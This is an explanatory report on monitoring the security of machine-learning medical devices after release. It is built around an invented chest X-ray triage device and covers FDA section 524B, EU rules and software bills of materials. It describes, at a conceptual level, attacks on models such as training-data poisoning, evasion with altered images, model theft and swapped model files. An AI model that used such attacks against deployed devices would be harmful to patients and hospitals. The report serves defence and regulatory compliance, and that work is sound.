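# Monitoring the security of machine-learning medical devices after release

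## How machine-learning medical devices can be attacked

A machine-learning (ML) medical device is a regulated product whose output depends on a model learned from data. Some of these devices are software that runs on an ordinary computer or phone, and others include hardware from the same manufacturer. They help doctors read scans, interpret heart rhythms and set insulin doses. Attackers can break into them as they can into any networked computer, and they can also attack the model, which most hospital computers don't have. A regulator examines a device's security before it goes on sale, but researchers and criminals keep finding new flaws in its parts during the years it is in use. US law requires manufacturers of connected devices to keep watching for these flaws.

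The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorized. The FDA warns that the list is incomplete, because the agency finds entries by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries. The agency's news log, *CDRH New* (2026), records an update to the list on 4 September 2026. Thirteen days later, Mesko (2026) counted 1,614 devices on it in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them (76%), cardiovascular medicine for 154 and neurology for 76. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) gives a total of about 1,016 for December 2024, so the list has grown by more than half in under two years, while the share for imaging has hardly changed. Mesko found no authorized device that uses generative AI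 or a large language model, so attacks specific to chatbots currently have few targets among these devices.

### The path of one X-ray

Public documents seldom describe a real device closely enough for a worked example. In *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024) had to guess the learning method of some products from the task they perform, because neither the FDA summary nor the manufacturer's website named it. The example here is therefore an invented device, software that flags suspected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. It runs on a Linux server inside the hospital's network. One part receives images in DICOM, the standard format and network protocol for medical images. Another part is a neural network built with PyTorch, a widely used open-source machine-learning library. The X-ray machines come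 from other makers. The software is in use at 400 hospitals, in three released versions (1.0, 1.1 and 2.0).

Similar products are on the market. The FDA's *Product Classification* lists them in a separate category, radiological triage and notification software, which helps to put urgent images first. In July, the FDA (2026) cleared one called CXRDetectAI, which takes chest X-rays from the hospital's archive and marks each as "critical" or "routine". The maker of another recommends a specialized server on the hospital's local network, according to the product's FDA summary, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces.

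The image's path begins when a technician takes the X-ray. The X-ray machine is a computer whose operating system and network software come from its manufacturer, which sometimes stops updating them. An attacker who controls the machine can change the image before anyone sees it. The machine saves the image as a DICOM file, which holds the pixels and a header with the patient's name, the date, the view and the way the pixels encode brightness. A wrong header can cause harm even if the pixels are correct, for instance by linking an image of a healthy lung to the wrong patient.

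The file then crosses the network to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), the archive where radiologists view images. If the hospital has not encrypted this traffic, someone with access to the network can read or alter images in transit. Someone with access to the archive can do the same to stored images at any time.

The PACS forwards a copy of the image to the device. The device's DICOM receiver is the most exposed part of the software because it has to accept and parse files from outside. A malformed file may crash the receiver or, if the code has a certain kind of bug, make the server run instructions hidden in the file. A receiver that does not check the sender will also accept images from any machine that can connect to it.

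Next the software decodes the pixels, resizes the image and normalizes it, adjusting its brightness to the range of the training images. The FDA's (2024) summary for a similar product, VUNO Med-Chest X-ray Triage, describes the same sequence of resizing, normalizing and classifying. The libraries that decompress images can contain flaws, and so can the brightness scaling. A small scaling mistake might darken every image from one brand of X-ray machine, even without an attacker.

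The PyTorch model turns the prepared image into a number between 0 and 1, and the software flags the image if the number exceeds a threshold. An attacker who controls the server can stop the device from flagging images by replacing the model file or raising the threshold in a configuration file. Mitra and colleagues list compromised configuration files among the ways to tamper with a model. The model also makes mistakes when nobody has tampered with it, so an analyst cannot treat a single wrong answer as a sign of attack. CXRDetectAI's maker tested the software on 839 X-rays, 190 of which showed a collapsed lung. According to the FDA summary, it caught 97.4% of the collapsed lungs, missing about five, and wrongly flagged about 3% of the images without one.

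Finally, the device sends its result back to PACS, and a mark appears beside the image in the radiologist's worklist. The result can get lost or be attached to the wrong examination, and if ransomware has locked the server, no result is sent. In CXRDetectAI, as in the invented device, the software sends no separate alarm to the doctor and removes nothing from the reading queue. Radiologists still read unmarked X-rays in the usual order and make the diagnosis themselves. A missed flag therefore only causes delay, provided that radiologists do not start treating unmarked images as cleared. That delay can be dangerous because a collapsed lung can quickly become fatal. A false flag does less harm, but a large number of them would make real emergencies harder to spot.

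### Component vulnerabilities, peripherals and model weaknesses

A component vulnerability is a mistake in the code or design of a particular piece of software, firmware (the software built into hardware) or hardware. The invented device could have one in its Linux system, DICOM receiver, image decoders, PyTorch, or the smaller libraries on which all of these depend. Someone can usually identify the faulty lines, and a corrected version can replace them. Such flaws are common and are not specific to machine learning. Mitra and colleagues cite a study that found 993 vulnerabilities in about 966 medical devices of all kinds, from 117 vendors.

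A peripheral is equipment or software, often from another maker, that feeds data to the device or acts on its output. For the invented device, the X-ray machines, PACS and radiologists' workstations are all peripherals. Their flaws are also component vulnerabilities in the wide sense, but they need separate attention because the device's manufacturer cannot choose or repair the peripherals. Elnawawy and colleagues observe that even predicting what a customer will connect is hard. Two hospitals that run the same version of the device can therefore be exposed to quite different attacks. According to an FBI notice that Mitra and colleagues cite, about 53% of connected hospital devices had known critical vulnerabilities.

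An attacker can use a peripheral to carry out false data injection, which means altering the data that reaches a model in use so that it gives a wrong output. This can happen even if the server is secure and the model is sound, because the data is already false when it arrives. Mitra and colleagues, whose earlier survey found 11 of 15 devices open to such attacks, call them the easiest to execute and the hardest to detect, though this is more a judgement than a measurement. Elnawawy and colleagues give a reason why they are easier to execute, which is that an attack during use requires fewer altered inputs than an attack on the training data.

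Connections between products also change how serious a flaw is. Elnawawy and colleagues describe a patient whose insulin-advice app draws on a glucose meter and a smartphone. A flaw in the meter lets an intruder change readings, while a flaw in the phone only lets an intruder view data, including meal times and recent insulin doses. An attacker who knows these can invent glucose readings plausible enough for the app to accept. An analyst who rated the two products separately would underrate the phone's flaw.

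A model weakness is a way to make a learned model err or leak data that lies in what it learned and not in a coding mistake. The FDA's draft guidance of 2025 on AI-enabled devices, as Mitra and colleagues report, names several risks under this head, among them:

- **Poisoning**: someone slips false or mislabelled examples into the training data, so that the finished model errs, either generally or only on images with some chosen feature.
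- **Evasion**: someone alters an input at the time of use so that the model misjudges it. The changes to the pixels are often too faint for a radiologist to notice.
- **Model inversion**: someone works backwards from the model's outputs, or from its internal numbers, to information about the patients whose data trained it.
- **Model theft**: someone copies the model, for example by sending it many inputs, recording the answers and training an imitation on them. The thief can then sell the copy, or practise evasion on it in private.

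Evasion overlaps with false data injection, but it depends on a defect in what the model learned. An attacker who replaces a patient's X-ray with a healthy patient's has injected false data, and even a perfect model would give the wrong answer for the patient being examined. A better model therefore helps against evasion but not against this kind of swap.

The risk of poisoning depends on when a device's model learns. VUNO's product uses what its FDA summary calls a "locked" algorithm, which always gives the same result for the same input. If the invented device's model is locked too, nobody can poison it through the images it processes from day to day. An attacker would have to reach the training data, and could do so through the hospitals if the manufacturer collects X-rays from its customers to train the next version. Elnawawy and colleagues consider this feasible if an attacker controls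 shared hospital equipment for long enough to alter many patients' data. A drawback of locking is that an altered image that deceives version 2.0 in one hospital will also deceive it in every other hospital.

Researchers have demonstrated attacks on medical models in experiments, but these fall short of attacks in a working hospital. The more immediate difficulty for the person who keeps the device's records is that a model's weakness is spread across the very large set of numbers it learned, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. The manufacturer may have to retrain the model or add checks around it, and then show that it still finds collapsed lungs.

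### How a device becomes insecure without changing

A disclosed software flaw normally receives an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that gives each flaw an identifier. The identifier lets a library's author, a device manufacturer and a hospital be sure they are discussing the same flaw. A patch is a change to the software that removes a flaw. An exploit is a working method, often a small program, for taking advantage of one. Many disclosed flaws have no public exploit. In the study that Mitra and colleagues cite, 160 of the 993 flaws had one.

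Suppose that versions 1.0 and 1.1 of the invented device have included an open-source library for unpacking compressed images since their release. (The library, the flaw and the dates are invented.) On a Monday in October 2026, a researcher announces that the library fails to check the stated size of an image. A malformed file can make the library write beyond the memory set aside for the image, and an attacker who gets such a file to the DICOM receiver may be able to take over the server. The library's maintainers release a patch the same day, and a CVE entry appears.

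The security risk of a device can rise after release even if nothing on its servers changes. Elnawawy and colleagues define risk as the probability that someone exploits a vulnerability, together with the potential loss. Suppose a software library on the servers has a flaw that the review before sale could not have listed because no one had reported it. When a CVE entry describes the flaw and a patch is released, the potential loss stays the same, but the probability of exploitation rises because anyone can read the description and compare the patched library with the old one to find the mistake. The probability can also rise without a CVE entry, when a researcher publishes a new way to deceive the type of neural network that the device uses.

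The library's patch protects hospitals only after the manufacturer has built the corrected library into a new version of the device, tested that the software still reads X-rays properly, and got it installed. Until then, hospitals on versions 1.0 and 1.1 keep sending X-rays through a receiver whose flaw is now public. Version 2.0 uses a different library and needs none of this, so the right response to a single CVE entry depends on the device version.

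## How monitoring after release differs from review before sale

The reviewer who examines a device before sale and the analyst who monitors it after release study the same software and use many of the same documents. But the analyst has to deal with flaws the reviewer could not have known about, in hospitals whose networks the reviewer never saw. For example, a reviewer who examined version 1.1 of the hypothetical device before its sale could not have known about the October flaw in its image library.

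| | Premarket review | Postmarket monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is this version secure enough to sell? | Is every version in use still secure enough, given what people have learned since? |
| Date of the evidence | The submission, plus any answers to the regulator's questions | Today; each disclosure, incident or test can change it |
| Knowledge of the installation | Expected hospitals and worst-case assumptions | Real networks, peripherals and settings, as far as hospitals reveal them |
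| Who does the work | The manufacturer compiles the file and the regulator examines it | The manufacturer, helped by hospitals, suppliers and outside researchers |
| What ends it | The regulator's decision | The end of support, even if hospitals keep using the device |
| What counts as failure | The regulator accepts a weakness that a sound file would have exposed | The manufacturer misses a relevant finding, misjudges it or acts too late |

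Even after release, a manufacturer may know little about how its device is installed. In *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, guidance issued in February 2026, the FDA accepts that manufacturers may be unable to account for every environment and advises them to plan for the least secure network they expect. The maker of the invented device might know that 90 hospitals (an invented number) still run version 1.0, but not how many have isolated the server from the rest of the network.

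A new flaw in a released device does not prove that the review before sale or the monitoring after release was done badly, since the FDA holds that no device can be completely secure. To judge the monitoring, an auditor has to look at dates. The FDA recommends that manufacturers track the percentage of identified vulnerabilities they have patched, the time from identifying a vulnerability to patching it, and the time from the patch's release to its installation in the field. These measures cover only identified vulnerabilities, so a manufacturer that seldom looks for flaws can score well. The auditor should therefore also compare the date a flaw became public with the date it entered the vulnerability record, which is the dated list of every component vulnerability and model weakness considered for the device, with the decision on each and the reason.

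### Which premarket documents stay useful

The threat model is the manufacturer's account of how someone might attack the device and what would prevent it. It also records the assumptions behind the design, so an analyst can check a new finding against them. The FDA, for example, suggests cautiously assuming that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay its traffic. A threat model built on that assumption stays accurate longer, because a new flaw in a network switch only gives the attacker access that the designers had already assumed. If the designers instead assume that the network is secure, the threat model can suddenly become wrong. Suppose the designers of version 1.0 assumed that all images would come from X-ray machines inside the hospital. That stops being true when a hospital connects an outside clinic, and the manufacturer may never hear of it.

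The software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a product's software components and their versions, can go out of date in two ways. If someone updates the Linux system without updating the list, the list is wrong. The list can also stay accurate while the facts about its components change, as they did when the image library's flaw became public. The FDA also asks for each component's level of support and end-of-support date, which an analyst has to recheck because suppliers change their plans and volunteer projects become inactive.

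Test reports probably go out of date fastest. In a penetration test, specialists try to break into the device, and a clean result holds only for the version they tested and the methods they used. The FDA wants the report to describe the test's scope, duration and methods, so a later analyst can see what the testers didn't try. If they sent the DICOM receiver malformed headers but no malformed compressed images, their clean result is no evidence about the October flaw. A successful attack stays relevant for longer. The FDA reasons that if a tester could exploit a weakness, real attackers will probably find it easier to do so over time. It recommends further security testing after release at intervals that suit the risk, such as every year.

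The premarket file also gives the analyst the first entries for the vulnerability record. Manufacturers should list the known vulnerabilities in their components and assess the risk of each. If they postpone a fix to a later release, the FDA wants to know when that release will come out and how long it will take to reach devices already in use. An auditor can easily check later whether the manufacturer kept to that schedule.

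### Section 524B of the US statute

Congress made monitoring a legal duty for most connected devices in December 2022, when it added section 524B, *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Subsection (b) sets out the duties of a company that submits a "cyber device" to the FDA for authorization.

Subsection (b)(1) requires a plan to monitor, identify and address vulnerabilities and exploits that appear after release. The plan must provide for coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which an outside researcher reports a flaw privately and agrees with the manufacturer on when to publish it. The manufacturer must address problems "as appropriate" and "in a reasonable time", but Congress did not specify a number of days.

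**Subsection (b)(2)** concerns the work itself. The company must maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and "related systems" are secure. The FDA takes related systems to include update servers and connections to hospital networks. The company must also make patches available on two schedules:

- Under (A), it patches "known unacceptable vulnerabilities" on a regular cycle, whose length it has to justify.
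- Under (B), it patches critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible, without waiting for the next cycle. An uncontrolled risk, in the FDA's terms, is a remaining risk of patient harm that is not acceptable.

The FDA reads (A) to include some flaws whose risk to patients is already acceptable, because regular updates also keep the software supportable. A company that violates (b)(2) commits a prohibited act under the same statute. But the duty is only to make patches available, so a manufacturer's full compliance doesn't show that hospitals have installed the patches or that patients are protected.

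Subsection (b)(3) requires manufacturers to give the government a software bill of materials (SBOM) that includes commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components. It doesn't require them to give the SBOM to hospitals, but the FDA separately recommends that they give customers continuous access to a machine-readable one.

### Devices outside the statute

A product counts as a cyber device if it can connect to the internet, has technological characteristics that could be vulnerable to attack, and includes software that the company has validated, installed or authorized. The FDA interprets the ability to connect so broadly that few devices with software are excluded. Bluetooth is enough, and so is a USB or serial port capable of an internet connection, even if the manufacturer never intended anyone to connect the device. The invented device runs on a networked server and would qualify even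 in a hospital that blocks the server's internet access. The U.S. Code also lets the health secretary exempt types of device by publishing a list.

Other devices meet the definition but are not subject to the duty. Section 524B applies to a company that makes a premarket submission, so it does not cover a device that needs none, though the FDA extends its recommendations to such devices. According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the requirements also do not apply to submissions made before 29 March 2023, but if the manufacturer later makes a change that needs review, the law applies to the new submission.

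Suppose the manufacturer submitted version 1.0 of the invented device in 2022 and version 2.0 in 2024, and that version 1.1 was a small change that needed no review (these details are also invented). Only version 2.0 was reviewed under section 524B. If an analyst therefore dropped the older versions from the record, it would omit the two versions that contain the flawed library. The FDA recommends that the plan account for devices that are no longer sold but still in use, and Congress left the agency's general power over the safety of older devices intact.

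### What the FDA expects in the monitoring plan

The February 2026 guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer may satisfy the statute in another way. It is still the best guide to what a US reviewer will look for. The FDA recommends that the plan cover:

- who is responsible;
- which sources they watch for vulnerabilities, by what methods and how often;
- how they find and address flaws listed in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps;
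- periodic security testing;
- the timeline for developing and releasing patches;
- the update process, and how quickly updates can reach devices;
- the procedure for coordinated vulnerability disclosure;
- how the manufacturer will tell customers about coming patches and other remedies.

The agency does not specify how often the manufacturer should check its sources or how long the patch cycle should be. It notes that a connected surgical robot may pose far more risk than a connected thermometer, which affects how long a cycle the manufacturer can justify. But it adds that an intruder may use the thermometer to reach other equipment, so the manufacturer cannot base the cycle on the thermometer's function alone.

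The manufacturer submits this plan before sale, and the FDA reviews it as part of the submission. A reviewer can judge whether the plan names suitable sources and a credible timeline, but not whether anyone will follow it. If earlier versions of the device are already on the market, the patching figures described above offer some evidence of that. The FDA recommends including these figures in new submissions and in the annual reports that follow premarket approval, the strictest route to market. The invented device would more likely use the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA might then see no figures until the next submission.

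The FDA guidance adds very little for AI components. It mentions AI once, to explain that its general security objectives also apply to devices containing AI. The recommended plan includes no steps specific to models, such as following research on evasion or retesting a model when a new attack appears.

The FDA accepts a shorter file for changes unlikely to affect cybersecurity, and its example is a change to an algorithm that leaves the architecture, software structure and connectivity alone. This example could mislead a manufacturer. A retrained neural network could fit the description, yet poisoned examples may have entered with the new training data, and an altered image that failed to deceive the old model may deceive the new one. The agency does reserve the right to consider known security concerns for any type of change. Its 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices addresses the problem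 more directly. Mitra and colleagues report that it lists performance drift caused by an adversary among the risks. Such drift appears only after release. Manufacturers would do well to include model weaknesses in their plans before the FDA asks them to.

### Duties in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, treats security as part of a general duty to monitor a device. Article 83 requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on quality, performance and safety throughout a device's lifetime. Article 84 requires a written monitoring plan as part of the technical documentation, so here too the plan exists before sale. For riskier devices, Article 86 adds a periodic safety report, due at least every year for classes IIb and III and at least every two years for class IIa. These articles do not mention software vulnerabilities, but Annex I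 requires software makers to manage risks that include information security. A newly found flaw can change the risk assessment, which the manufacturer must use its monitoring to keep current.

The AI Act is more explicit about models. A medical device that contains AI generally counts as high-risk if the Medical Device Regulation requires an outside body to assess it, as is usual for diagnostic software. Article 15 requires a high-risk device to resist attempts to alter its use, outputs or performance, and to remain secure throughout its life. Where appropriate, the manufacturer must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with ready-made parts used in training), evasion and attacks on confidentiality. Article 72 requires a monitoring system that lets the manufacturer evaluate whether the device continues to meet the high-risk requirements, including those in Article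 15, so monitoring must cover resistance to attacks on the model. Manufacturers may build this monitoring into the surveillance system they already run.

Neither article binds medical device manufacturers yet. As adopted in 2024, the act applies its high-risk duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. A month later, it proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the act, where most of the high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly. Manufacturers should therefore check the date in the current consolidated text before planning around it.

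The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, exempts products covered by the Medical Device Regulation, but it can still apply to a commercial operating system or a network switch sold separately. Since 11 September 2026, makers of products under the act have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities to the authorities and inform affected users. The maker of the invented device might receive such a warning as a customer.

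### What public summaries reveal about premarket files

Mitra and colleagues studied how well manufacturers assess security before sale by looking for a method of security risk assessment in the device summaries that the FDA publishes. In data up to April 2025, the manufacturers of more than 65% of the devices either described no method or used one that the researchers considered inadequate. Until 2014, no summary mentioned a security risk assessment. Such mentions have since become more common, which the researchers take as a sign of growing awareness.

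The figure groups manufacturers that said nothing about security with those whose practice was poor, and the two cases should be interpreted differently. A public summary is a short extract, while the threat model, SBOM and test reports are in a confidential file. A manufacturer that wrote nothing about security in its summary may have submitted hundreds of pages on it to the FDA. The total also includes many devices authorized before section 524B took effect, so it is a poor estimate of how companies prepare their files now. The researchers also set a demanding standard. They regard existing assessment techniques as insufficient for interconnected ML systems and developed their own tools to improve on them.

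The summaries can also make a device seem more secure than it is, because a statement that the manufacturer performed a penetration test doesn't show what the testers found or what the manufacturer fixed. The finding is therefore better evidence of what outsiders can learn than of how secure the devices are. A hospital that wants to know more should ask the manufacturer for the SBOM, the list of network ports and the planned end-of-support date, all of which the FDA suggests including in the information for users.

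### Whether to put effort into design or monitoring

Mitra and colleagues argue for finding weaknesses before sale, partly because this reduces the cost of dealing with threats later. One of their examples is IDx-DR v2.3, which detects diabetic eye disease and uses a camera supplied with a Windows 7 computer. They list the system as approved in 2022, but Microsoft had ended regular support for Windows 7 in January 2020, so this weakness could be found before approval. If the manufacturer changes the design before release, it also doesn't have to persuade every hospital that uses the device to install an update.

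Good design can limit the damage from flaws that nobody has found. The FDA recommends isolating processes so that an intruder who takes over one part of the software cannot easily reach the rest. If the invented device unpacked images in an isolated process with few privileges, the October flaw might have let an attacker crash that process but not control the server.

Those who favour monitoring can reply that designers have to guess which protections they will need and cannot foresee every peripheral or attack. Isolation might contain the image library's flaw but do nothing against a new way of altering X-rays to deceive the model. Manufacturers may also neglect monitoring once a device is sold. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the trade publication MedTech Dive that monitoring standards for AI are looser than they should be. Owens said that vendors are responsible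 for ensuring their products continue to work well, but that, in Owens's experience, this does not always happen. This is one person's experience and concerns performance more than security, but the incentive is similar because a company earns little from rechecking a product it has already sold.

An analyst who watches every vulnerability database may still be unable to help if the device cannot receive updates safely, keeps no logs, or contains unlisted components. Manufacturers should therefore probably spend their design budget first on whatever makes later repair possible, such as reliable updates, an accurate SBOM and components they can replace separately. Spending more on predicting particular attacks brings less certain returns. This judgement is based on how design and monitoring depend on each other, and the FDA's guidance gives no figures that would settle how to divide the money.

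### The FDA's question about generative AI

The FDA has raised a version of this choice for devices that use generative AI, which produces open-ended text or images. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper and asked for comments by 19 October. It received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). The agency states on its page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposed change of policy.

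According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards, because reviewers cannot test every input and output of an open-ended system. Possible measures include repeating benchmark tests periodically, having clinicians review samples of the output, and watching for a decline in performance. The agency also asks how manufacturers, hospitals and others should divide this work.

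In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), a regulatory consultant, doubts that the FDA would readily make the exchange. Lenz points out that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data from after release to resolve some uncertainty about a device's effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to rely on such data. Lenz also identifies a gap in the existing quality rules, which require new verification after release when a device's design changes, although a generative model's performance may drift without any design change.

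These measures mainly check performance, and would cover only part of a security analyst's work. A device with an unexploited flaw in its image library would still pass a repeated benchmark. The benchmark could, however, reveal a replaced model file or an unannounced change to a model that the manufacturer rents from another company. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA asks specifically how manufacturers should detect unannounced changes to rented models. The invented device avoids this difficulty because its manufacturer controls the model and releases it in fixed versions.

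## Listing what the device contains and connects to

An analyst can match a new flaw to a device only if the device's records list the affected component. When the October flaw in the image library became public, an analyst could search those records for the library's name, but if the manufacturer had never recorded it, the search would find nothing and the analyst would probably conclude that the device was safe. In July, CISA and 17 partner organizations published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which supports this reasoning: if a component isn't in the SBOM, the recipient should be able to conclude that its flaws don't affect the product. The recipient can safely draw that conclusion only if the SBOM is complete.

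For the invented device, the manufacturer's analyst could build the list in this order:

1. Record every software component in each released version, with its exact version number.
2. Record the model: its type, the sources of its training data, any pretrained model it started from, its file format and where it runs.
3. Record the peripherals and the protocols that connect them to the device.
4. Record the cryptographic algorithms that protect data, logins and updates.
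5. Record which version of the device runs at each hospital.

### Software components

A tool usually generates the SBOM, either from the source code before the build (the step that turns source code into a runnable program) or from the finished program afterwards. The two results can differ, so CISA wants the SBOM to state which tool made it and at what stage. A list made after the build is closer to what hospitals run, although the tool may fail to recognize a library inside a larger program.

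Two SBOM formats are widely used: SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from OWASP, a software security non-profit. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) reports that organizations often prefer SPDX for licences and provenance and CycloneDX for managing vulnerabilities. Either format works for the invented device if the manufacturer's tools can read it.

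CISA's baseline has 17 fields. Nine describe the SBOM itself, including its author, date and version, and the other eight describe each component. The entry below is for the faulty image library in version 1.1 of the device. The library's name, "Unpix", and all the values are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Unpix |
| Producer | Unpix Project |
| Version | 2.3.1 |
| Identifiers | `pkg:pypi/unpix@2.3.1` and `cpe:2.3:a:unpix_project:unpix:2.3.1:*:*:*:*:*:*:*` |
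| Hash value | `7c1e09…` (64 characters in full) |
| Hash algorithm | SHA-256 |
| Licence | MIT |
| Dependency relationship | The DICOM receiver includes Unpix |

The hash is a value that a program computes from the file's contents. If the copy on a hospital's server has a different hash, it is not the file listed in the SBOM.

### Matching an entry to a vulnerability

The first identifier is a package URL, which consists of the package's source (here PyPI, the public index of Python packages), name and version. Suppose the vulnerability entry for the October flaw names the package `pkg:pypi/unpix` and gives the affected versions as 2.0.0 up to, but not including, 2.3.4. A matching tool first checks that the source and name are identical, then that the package version on the device falls within the range. The device has version 2.3.1, so the tool reports a match. The analyst still has to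 find out whether an attacker can reach the faulty code in this device.

The second identifier follows Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), the naming scheme of the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The letter "a" means application, and the vendor, product and version follow. The asterisks stand for details that the identifier leaves open, such as the language or the hardware. CPE also covers operating systems and equipment, which often have no package URL, but it depends on everyone using the same vendor and product names. If the SBOM's author writes `unpix` for the vendor and the NVD uses `unpix_project`, an exact search finds nothing and gives no error message. The search also finds nothing if the NVD hasn't yet added a product name to the flaw's entry.

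False matches can also occur when a Linux distributor fixes an old version of a library without moving to the new one, because the main version number still looks vulnerable. In such cases, the SBOM should identify the distributor's package and its full version, not just the original project.

### The model

The model needs its own entry because the PyTorch entry covers only the code that runs it. For the invented device, the entry might describe a convolutional neural network, a type that detects visual patterns. The manufacturer started from a public image model, trained it further on X-rays from six hospitals, saved it in a PyTorch file and installed it on each hospital's server. (These details are invented.)

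The analyst needs to know the model type to recognize relevant research on evasion, and the training sources to respond if someone reports tampering with a dataset. The analyst also needs to know the pretrained base, since a hidden defect in it may have passed into the device's model. The file format matters because PyTorch's traditional format can contain code that runs when a program opens the file, whereas the newer safetensors format is designed to hold only numbers and their descriptions.

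In CycloneDX, a model is a component with the type "machine-learning-model". OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, issued in March 2026, recommends recording the pretrained base as an "ancestor" of the model and shows how to list each model file as a separate component. A manufacturer can also describe a private dataset without publishing it. CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* summarizes other fields, which cover the model's task, performance and known limitations. The guide states that the model section drew heavily on one early toolkit and will be significantly improved.

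The working group behind SPDX's AI and Dataset profiles considered 103 possible fields and kept 36. Rajbahadur and colleagues explain that the group put adoption before completeness, so it made few fields compulsory and postponed the more ambitious ones. According to nd-crane's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, a public guide to the fields, an AI entry must include the supplier, download location, version, purpose and release time, all of which would suit any ordinary program. The fields specific to a learned model are optional, so a valid SPDX file may omit the model's type. According to SPDX's *informationAboutTraining* page, training data, algorithms and techniques are all described in a single text field. People can read this field, but software cannot reliably search it for a particular base model. The Dataset profile is more structured and records a dataset's origin, preparation and known biases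 separately.

Neither format's model section has a dedicated field for attacks the manufacturer has tried on the model, though a general metrics field could hold a robustness score. The voluntary minimum elements that the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) lists for an AI system's SBOM come closer to what a security analyst needs, because they include the model's hash, its predecessors, measures of robustness and a link to known vulnerabilities.

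Published models often lack the information that these fields are meant to hold. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated an AI bill of materials, which extends an SBOM to models and datasets, for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads on the public sharing site Hugging Face. The required structural fields were always present, but the fields for limitations and safety risks were often empty or thin. The tool could collect only what the models' publishers had posted, so the study does not show what manufacturers' internal records contain. But a manufacturer that builds on a public model may need information that nobody has published.

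### A model hosted by another company

Suppose the manufacturer adds a feature in version 3.0 that sends the doctor's written request to a general-purpose language model and displays a one-line summary beside the X-ray. Another company hosts the language model and can replace it overnight without changing the files on the hospital's server. Version 3.0 may therefore behave differently on two dates, and the version number alone no longer identifies the software in use.

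The analyst should record the provider, the most specific model version it offers, the network address, the instructions and settings that the device sends, and the date when someone last confirmed these details. The manufacturer cannot compute a hash because it doesn't have the model file, so it should enter the hash as unknown. CISA asks authors to distinguish information they don't have from information they are withholding. A hospital can then judge whether it's worth asking the manufacturer for more.

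CISA describes a similar difficulty with cloud software, which can change so often that an SBOM for every change might overwhelm both the producer and the customer. CISA suggests automated snapshots, but a device manufacturer can collect these only if the provider offers them. The contract should therefore require notice before the model changes. Choosing a fixed model version also helps, although the provider may still change the filters or other software around it.

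### Peripherals and protocols

Mitra and colleagues use two questionnaires to identify a device's peripherals and the technology in them. The first asks the manufacturer what a peripheral must have in order to work with the device, such as Bluetooth or a USB connection. The analyst then looks for commercial products that meet those conditions. The second covers the device and each compatible product, with questions in four areas:

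- how people enter and check data, and how the system detects anomalies;
- the name and version of each communication protocol, and whether it uses encryption;
- whether electromagnetic radiation can disturb the equipment, and what shielding it has;
- its firmware, hardware, operating system and external libraries.

For each of the hypothetical device's peripherals, the list should give the model, the operating system, and whether images travel over an encrypted connection. Writing only "DICOM" would not show this, because some hospitals encrypt their DICOM connections and others do not.

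The best-known evidence for including peripherals is the manual study already mentioned, in which Mitra and colleagues judged 11 of 15 authorized devices open to false data injection. Elnawawy and colleagues explain the method in a version that covers 20 devices. They identified or guessed each device's learning method from public documents, then searched the research literature for attacks on that method. Next, they identified compatible peripherals and communication channels and searched papers and vulnerability databases for a flaw that would let an attacker read or alter the data. One flaw was enough, since they weren't compiling a full list.

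In the 15-device table, 11 entries cite a known flaw in connected equipment or services, and the other four name only a general route such as Bluetooth or the internet. For example, MammoScreen, which is used to look for breast cancer, can receive images from a PACS server with a known flaw. The 20-device version also cites a remotely exploitable flaw in X-ray machines. PACS servers and X-ray machines both feed the invented device.

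Elnawawy and colleagues did not break into the 11 products, and they caution that a published attack on a type of algorithm doesn't establish that a particular device is vulnerable to it. A hospital might also have patched the peripheral or isolated it from the network. The 11-in-15 proportion is not an estimate for all authorized devices, because the researchers chose products that had enough public information and came from many specialties.

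The count also depends on which equipment the researchers include. In the 20-device version, they found no flaw in the sensors that feed d-Nav, an insulin-dosing app, and only nine entries cite a flaw in a peripheral. The later table includes weaknesses in Android, the phone's operating system, and counts d-Nav among the 11. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often attacks would succeed, but it shows that an analyst who searches only for flaws in the device's own software will miss known ways to reach the model.

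### Cryptographic algorithms and installed versions

Cryptography needs a separate list because an algorithm can become unsafe without any mistake in the library that implements it, and a search for the library's name would then miss the problem. The analyst should record each algorithm, its key length, the software or hardware that implements it, and what it protects. For the invented device, the list would cover the connections that carry images, the staff logins and the signatures on software updates. Update signatures deserve particular attention because an attacker who can forge one may be able to install a false update.

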